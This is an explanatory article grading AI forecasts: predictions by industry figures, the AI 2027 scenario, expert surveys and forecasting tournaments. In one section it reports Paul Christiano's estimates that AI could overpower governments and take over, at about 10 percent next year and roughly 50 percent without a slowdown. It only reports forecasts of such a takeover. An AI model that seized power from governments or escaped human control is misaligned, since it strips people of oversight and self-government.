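Amodei's forecast is hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* judges it false in the relevant sense and rejects lines of code as a measure. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Both assessments could be right, because a model may write 90% of the lines of code at an AI company and far fewer at a bank.

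Altman was more cautious, writing that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce in 2025. A prediction with "may" in it is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for the event not happening. Musk used "probably" in 2024 but was more definite a year later, when he said that superintelligence might come in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure". AI is not yet smarter than people at everything, since even the best AI agent still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

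Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the most accurate forecast among the technologists. Ten months after it, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in a paper that Gowers would have recommended to a top journal. A strict grader could object that world-class mathematicians also choose problems and build theories, which AI has mostly not done. Even so, Schmidt was closer than OpenAI, which in 2025 expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

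Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks is more specific than almost any other in the table because it includes a list, a number and a date. It was also fairly safe, since AI usually doesn't master a hard task within a few months. His forecast about home robots is weaker because it is unclear how many sales would exceed "very little product".

Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only Yudkowsky's came true. *2025 in AI predictions* has a longer list, also mostly overestimates, but points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. The deadlines add to this bias. A prediction of superintelligence next year can be proved wrong within a year, while a prediction of 2060 can't be proved wrong until superintelligence arrives early or 2060 comes. Settled predictions therefore make optimists look worse, compared with sceptics, than a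 complete record would. In a broader scoring that compares whole groups, Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

### Current forecasts of AGI and AI takeover

Christiano, who lost the bet with Yudkowsky by expecting slower progress, now gives some of the most alarming forecasts. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an actual takeover next year lower, at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

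The table compares his forecasts with those of other prominent figures. Hassabis's forecast comes from the Free Press Journal article that describes his 1911 test, and Legg's comes from *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026).

| Who | When | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
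| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10 percent in 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | "Quite likely" by 2027 or 2028 |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI, with no definition given | Probably by January 2029 |
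| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | October 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person | About 2035 |
| LeCun | Before September 2026 | Human-level AI | About 2035 |

Forecasts by one person can seem to conflict. Besides the two forecasts in the table, Christiano told a Toronto audience that there was a "high risk" of takeover within three years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains that by takeover he means, for example, AI that has overpowered governments and makes the decisions people used to make. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), an introduction to his lectures, puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if developers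 build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

These figures are consistent because they concern different events, periods and conditions. A system that could overthrow the government might not try, or people might stop it. If a takeover requires such a system, dividing 10 percent by 33 percent suggests Christiano expects about three in ten such systems to be followed by a takeover within the year. The ratio is rough because the 33 percent figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, and the 10 percent figure may not be. The coin-flip estimate has no time limit, so it should be higher than a one-year estimate.

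Definitions also explain much of the difference between people's predictions. Hassabis and Legg founded the same company and presumably see much the same evidence, but Hassabis predicts a later date and sets a higher standard. His AGI must be able to invent a theory as Einstein did, whereas Legg's need only do what people can typically do. Altman gave no definition. His colleague Brockman said that AGI arrived in September, and by that standard Altman's forecast has already come true.

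Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published a model at the end of 2025 that dates several AI milestones. With every setting at his median, its dates were May 2031 for AI that automates coding, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. His forecast therefore shifts by more than three years depending on the milestone chosen as the definition, while the table's forecasts run from about 2027 to 2035.

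The date of a forecast matters about as much as its definitions. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland says that METR's report on Anthropic moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Karpathy spoke a year before that report and may have changed his mind too. So differences in definition and date could account for most of the gap between Karpathy's and Legg's forecasts, even if they agreed about how AI was progressing.

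Differences in definition explain less of the gap between LeCun and Amodei. LeCun thinks language models cannot lead to human-like intelligence, and Amodei's company is betting that they can. A shared definition would not settle that disagreement, though it would make it easier to tell who was right.

Anthropic has described its expectations in more detail than most companies. In 2025 it predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which it said would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every digital interface that people use at work, and reason through complex tasks for weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but asks for more precise wording and for intermediate predictions. Without those, nobody can tell whether the forecast is on track until shortly before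 its deadline. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI now meets an equivalent standard there. However, people could still reasonably disagree about what counts as "most disciplines".

### How AI 2027 has fared

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its coding in early 2027. This speeds up research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The scenario includes figures for revenue, benchmark scores and computing power, which readers can compare with real ones.

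Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, which can happen when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that things would move at least as fast. The team should therefore have expected reality to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario.

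*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares 15 of the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and expresses each result as a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is as fast as the scenario predicted. If a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in six months but took a year to do so, its multiplier is 0.5.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
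|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though the figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They thought these seven should not dominate the result, so they combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent.

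Suppose the seven computing predictions all score 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, score 0.5. The average of the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average of the five categories is 0.6. Both averages are valid, but averaging by category makes more sense for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, because companies can buy computers on schedule and still get less from them than expected.

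Averages can also hide large differences within a category. In a later discussion at Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that money scored 80 percent because valuation had moved at 44 percent of the predicted pace while revenue was ahead. If the score was a simple average of the two, revenue moved at about 116 percent of the predicted pace.

The lowest score, 17 percent, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Uplift is probably the most important measure in the scenario, since everything else in it depends on AI improving AI. But the score is misleading because it combines the pace of growth with an error in the starting level. Since 2025 the team has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift would have grown by 0.3,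 as predicted, but ended only 0.05 above the assumed starting point, giving a measured pace of 17 percent.

The time horizon comparison was similarly complicated. The 80 percent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had published. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. A critic of *AI 2027* could accurately quote the lower figure, and a defender the higher one.

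In the scenario, the rapid phase starts about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives at about 33 months. Dividing both figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the period later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the programming test on which progress had fallen far behind the forecast. But revenue had also moved further ahead of the scenario, and that spring Lifland said valuations had roughly caught up with it.

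In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but AI Futures Project concedes that this prediction appears to be wrong. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much public attention AI would receive. Some readers objected that this error should not count when judging the predicted pace of AI progress, because public concern does not make models improve faster. That is reasonable if the purpose is to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but the error still makes the scenario less accurate as a description of the world.

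The same revenue can look fast or slow depending on which scenario it is compared with. A mid-2026 scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence, found AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. *AI 2027* had projected less revenue by that date.

Then METR's report on Anthropic changed the team's view. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. On this measure, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The figure follows roughly from METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of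 the team's model.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the first prediction is slightly less likely than not to come true, and worries that some people are overreacting. *AI 2027* now looks too cautious on one measure, the one on which it had scored worst, but that depends on a single evaluation at one company.

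Kokotajlo has moved his predicted dates both later and earlier. His median for the explosive phase was 2027 when the team began writing the scenario and 2028 by publication. In early 2026 he expected full coding automation in 2029. By April he had brought that forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had tried the same method in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the future of AI year by year. In the forum post that introduced AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he admits that he had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

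He went through the results this year with the editor Clara Collier (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). In the essay, he predicted that hype about chatbots would build through 2023, with training runs that cost more than $100 million and enough revenue to pay for them. He predicted that models would write "notes to self" before answering, which is close to how reasoning models work. He also expected developers to then combine several models into "bureaucracies", in which the models check each other's output. People now call these agent frameworks. He foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China too, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

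Kokotajlo reasoned that once a model could predict text, the next step was to train it to write text, then to let it write at length before answering, and then to have several copies work together. He says he was partly lucky to get the years right. He was too cautious on some points. For example, he expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, but he says the number is in the billions.

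Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. He expected AI to flood the internet with it and to split Americans into political camps that used separate technology, but neither happened to nearly that extent. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He correctly predicted that agents would combine language models with reinforcement learning, but he expected them to be trained on games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies used mathematics, programming and web research.

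Kokotajlo was best at predicting what engineers would do next with a technology he understood, and worse at predicting what governments, voters and builders would do with it. He rejects the general claim that he overestimates AI's effect on the physical world, and points out that he predicted neither self-driving cars nor extra economic growth by 2026.

The predictions in Kokotajlo's essay are impressive but hard to score. He graded them himself, with a sympathetic interviewer, and acknowledges that those about chip factories lacked the numbers needed to judge them. His term "bureaucracies" sounds prophetic partly because readers now know which later developments to compare it with.

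A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in every detail. If it contains 20 independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, about 16 should be right, but the chance that all 20 are is only about 1 percent. Lifland makes a related point about *AI 2027* in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to test. Grading it claim by claim is fairer than rejecting it for one error.

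### Interests, wording and memory

Most of the people in these tables have something to gain from their predictions. Amodei, Altman and Musk need investors to believe that AI will soon be very valuable. LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models. Even warnings about AI's dangers can work as advertising, because they make the product sound powerful.

But a person's interests are a poor guide to which way their forecasts will be wrong. OpenAI stood to gain from promising great discoveries in 2026, but it promised small ones. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for now, which would cost OpenAI money. People inside the companies also see unreleased models and internal data, so the best-informed forecasters are often the least independent. Readers can use a record of dated forecasts to check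 how accurate someone has been without guessing their motives.

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to prove wrong, whether they are optimistic or skeptical. Amodei's 90 percent could refer to Anthropic's code or the world's, and Marcus's "very little product" could mean ten robots or ten thousand. One remedy is to agree on a judge. In 2025 Michael Druggan bet $1,000 that by the end of 2030 the mathematician Daniel Litt would say that AI had produced interesting mathematical research. The bet leaves "interesting" undefined, but both sides know that Litt's opinion will settle it. Litt said in May 2026 that he found the unit distance result exciting in itself, so Druggan looks likely to win.

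Kokotajlo names Legg as one of the people with the best records, because in the 2000s Legg was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s. It is unusual to hold to one date for so long and still find it plausible. But many people published dates for AGI in those years, and the ones that still look good are the easiest to remember, as with Gates's two demonstrations. Kokotajlo also mentions some failures on his own side, saying that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI by now, though he thinks many more people erred by dismissing it as science fiction.

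### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defense can be an excuse, because a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong, but direction is easier to predict than timing. We can predict that AI will reach some level if we know that it is improving and that nothing will stop it. To predict when, we also need to know how fast it is improving and how high that level is, and a small error in either changes the predicted date a lot.

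Suppose a task requires 30 more points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. AI gets there in a little over two years at 14 points a year, but takes five at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. Two people could therefore agree on what AI will eventually do and still give dates three years apart. Gates, who expected a plateau in 2023, was wrong about whether AI would keep improving over the next few years, rather than about how fast.

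In 2024 the AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so a sceptic who had said 1 percent would have scored much better. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis eleven months after the deadline. This does not change the scores for 2025, but a mathematician who used them to decide whose forecasts to trust for 2026 would have trusted the wrong person.

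## How expert surveys and forecasting tournaments fared against results

The organisers of a survey or forecasting tournament choose the questions, so everyone predicts the same thing for the same date. This makes it fairer to compare groups than it is when prominent technologists choose what to predict and how to word it. Since 2021, participants in most of these exercises have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Some came very close, though, and on a few questions they overestimated it.

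### The first contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best score was then about 7 percent. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, and it reached 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. Their forecasts were nearly right for a test of recognising actions in videos and slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

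Steinhardt had expected slow progress too, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. In his 2023 comparison, he and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best, followed by AI experts, superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. Steinhardt had an advantage because he made his forecasts just after seeing how badly the earlier forecasts had failed.

The experts and superforecasters in that comparison took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who predict the near future accurately tend to hold particular views on long-term risks. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting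 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
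| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though always below 50%. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models improved quickly, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

Both groups expected too much of green technology, so the superforecasters' low figures did not come from a general doubt about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also predicted that machines would remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

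Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

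### The AI 2025 survey

Respondents to a newer survey fared much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI scored the answers a year later. The respondents mostly found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

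| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks (human experts' standard = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
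| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two cells give a second figure because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right about benchmarks. It was excellent on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but less accurate on the other three when progress is measured in odds, the scale that Epoch AI's own index uses. On that scale, the Cybench score rose almost twice as far as forecast and the OSWorld score about 1.4 times as far, while the SWE-bench score, counted from o3's, rose only half as far. These errors partly cancel out, so the median forecast did well on average even though it missed three of the five benchmarks by a fair margin.

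They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks its models pose. The median was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, making the weapons forecast the clearest miss. Many respondents correctly argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but wrongly expected them to give non-experts little useful help in creating such weapons.

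People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance, so a year of benchmark results gave little reason to prefer their long-term view.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month and is due to run until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of the leading AI companies.

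Few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already overtaken several of the forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath close to its maximum by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected it | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | The median expert gave it a 60% chance | Navier–Stokes, September 2026, then the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
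| Best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts did not expect AI to reach the programming score until 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks.

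The forecast of the time horizon became outdated almost as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. When it opened, the record horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and three days before it closed METR published a result more than twice as long. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR's 50 percent horizon has done since 2023, it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027, so the experts must have expected a sharp slowdown.

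These early results make the panel look worse than a complete record might. If someone predicts a score of 33 percent for 2030, a higher score can show at any time that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The median expert expects self-driving cars to make 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. If the true figure turns out to be 8 percent, nobody will be able to confirm the error for another four years. Settled predictions by technologists have the opposite bias, because many had early deadlines.

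LEAP participants also forecast which past technologies AI will resemble by 2040 in its overall effect on society, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the spring of 2026 the experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. That adds up to a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63 percent in the summer of 2025. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public expected a smaller effect.

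Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months in which AI repeatedly beat the panel's forecasts, but they may be reasonable because the question is about significance rather than capability. Most of this year's famous mathematical results also came after the survey closed.

LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at 40 percent. The superforecasters' median date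 was 2047.

The panel's experts did not divide by profession. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than staff of AI companies, although Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI specialists differed on growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

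The first reports misdescribed a widely quoted forecast. *Introducing LEAP* originally gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes every software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 70 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if progress is moderate instead. She would predict a share of 25 percent, more than twice her probability of rapid progress. The institute has corrected the wording.

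In the panel's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, experts forecast what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, from about 2 percent recently. The median expert also expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, and life satisfaction to hardly change in either case. Only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored, and the results are decades away.

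### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, has the longest record. Its first survey did well when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts of 352 experts on twelve milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, with results as of 2023. Six of the median dates were too early and six too late, as you would expect from an unbiased group. The only result outside their 90 percent intervals was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten people.

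The later surveys did much worse on mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years (until about 2045) to prove theorems that a top journal would publish, and 27 years (until about 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The next survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. AI met both standards in 2026, about 28 years before that median date.

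Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same question differently can move the date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as this revision. The researchers probably did come to expect such machines sooner, since the two surveys were very similar, but the year itself is unreliable.

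### Todd's scoring

The broadest attempt to compare groups of forecasters is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

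Todd includes his own record. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. One objected on the forum page for *The case for AGI by 2030* that these leaders almost have to exaggerate to please investors. Todd had expected four sources of progress to keep working until 2028, and all four still do: larger pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and software that lets them act as agents. But he had also given figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and about half of them were too low.

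He joined the LEAP panel that August and made formal forecasts, which he calls rushed.

| Question | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
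| Share of work tasks that use AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most panellists had expected 4% |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Perhaps too high |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | 7% by December 2027 | Happened in 2026 |

Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33 percent, but both are far above what the panel expected. He counts the first two forecasts as clear misses and the next three as within his intervals. His worst forecast was on the Millennium Prize Problem. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making real discoveries. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

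The superforecasters' revenue estimate was closer than most of these. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts, also underestimated the largest company's revenue.

### Why Epoch AI and Todd reached different conclusions

Epoch AI found that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, whereas Todd found that almost everyone expected too little progress. Both can be right, because they scored different people on different questions.

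On FrontierMath, the timing of the survey explains much of Epoch AI's result. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3's score of 24 percent, announced in December 2024, already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents predicted much higher scores. If AI Digest had closed the survey two weeks after opening it, the median would have been too low within days, and Epoch AI would have had another example of forecasters underestimating progress.

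The deadlines also differ. The AI 2025 respondents forecast about a year ahead, while many LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040. The effect of a mistake about the pace of progress grows with time, so someone who expects half the true rate may be only slightly wrong after a year but very wrong after five.

But who the respondents were probably matters most. In January 2025 the AI 2025 group expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by that December. Todd, with seven more months of information, expected 32 percent by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less. Newsletter readers who expect human-level machines by 2030 are a poor sample of experts, but their expectations fit a year of fast progress.

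The two scorings also match on revenue. Epoch AI says its respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue.

### How forecasters explain their errors

The first of Todd's three reasons for his low forecasts is that he expected progress to fall back towards its pace before 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year on the fast trend and 7 on the slow one. After two years it would have risen by 28 points or 14, and a forecast halfway between them would be 21, which is a quarter too low if the fast trend continues. If both trends seemed equally likely, 21 was a sensible central estimate, but an interval too narrow to include 28 would have been a mistake.

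His second error was to add percentage points when growth was proportional. If a score rises from 2 percent to 4 percent in six months, a forecaster who adds 2 points every six months predicts 10 percent after another year and a half. If the odds of success double every six months instead, the score reaches 25 percent. Some AI 2025 respondents made the opposite error on SWE-bench and forecast too high. They expected the score to climb quickly towards 90 percent because it was on the steep part of its curve, but it reached only 80.9 percent.

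Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. The third, giving too little weight to further acceleration, is harder to correct because forecasters can't predict acceleration from a trend. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey, predicted on her site, Planned Obsolescence, that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, about as fast as before. Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its 11 November newsletter. Cotra also thought AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal would publish. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture less than five months into the year.

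Cotra had erred in the opposite direction in her forecasts for 2025, which were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where scores jumped a week after she answered. Anyone who predicted lower scores for 2026 based on that year alone would have done worse.

Some errors came from poor information about the present. AI Digest gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

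Several respondents also misjudged the companies, expecting them to publish low scores on Cybench because a high one would suggest that a model was dangerous and attract scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and did not look at how fast scores were rising. A few made plain mistakes, such as predicting a RE-Bench score above 1.82, roughly the highest that seems possible.

### What forecasters got right or overestimated

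Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and it has. These forecasts deserve less credit than a correct forecast of a large change, because anyone who simply assumed that nothing would change would also have been right.

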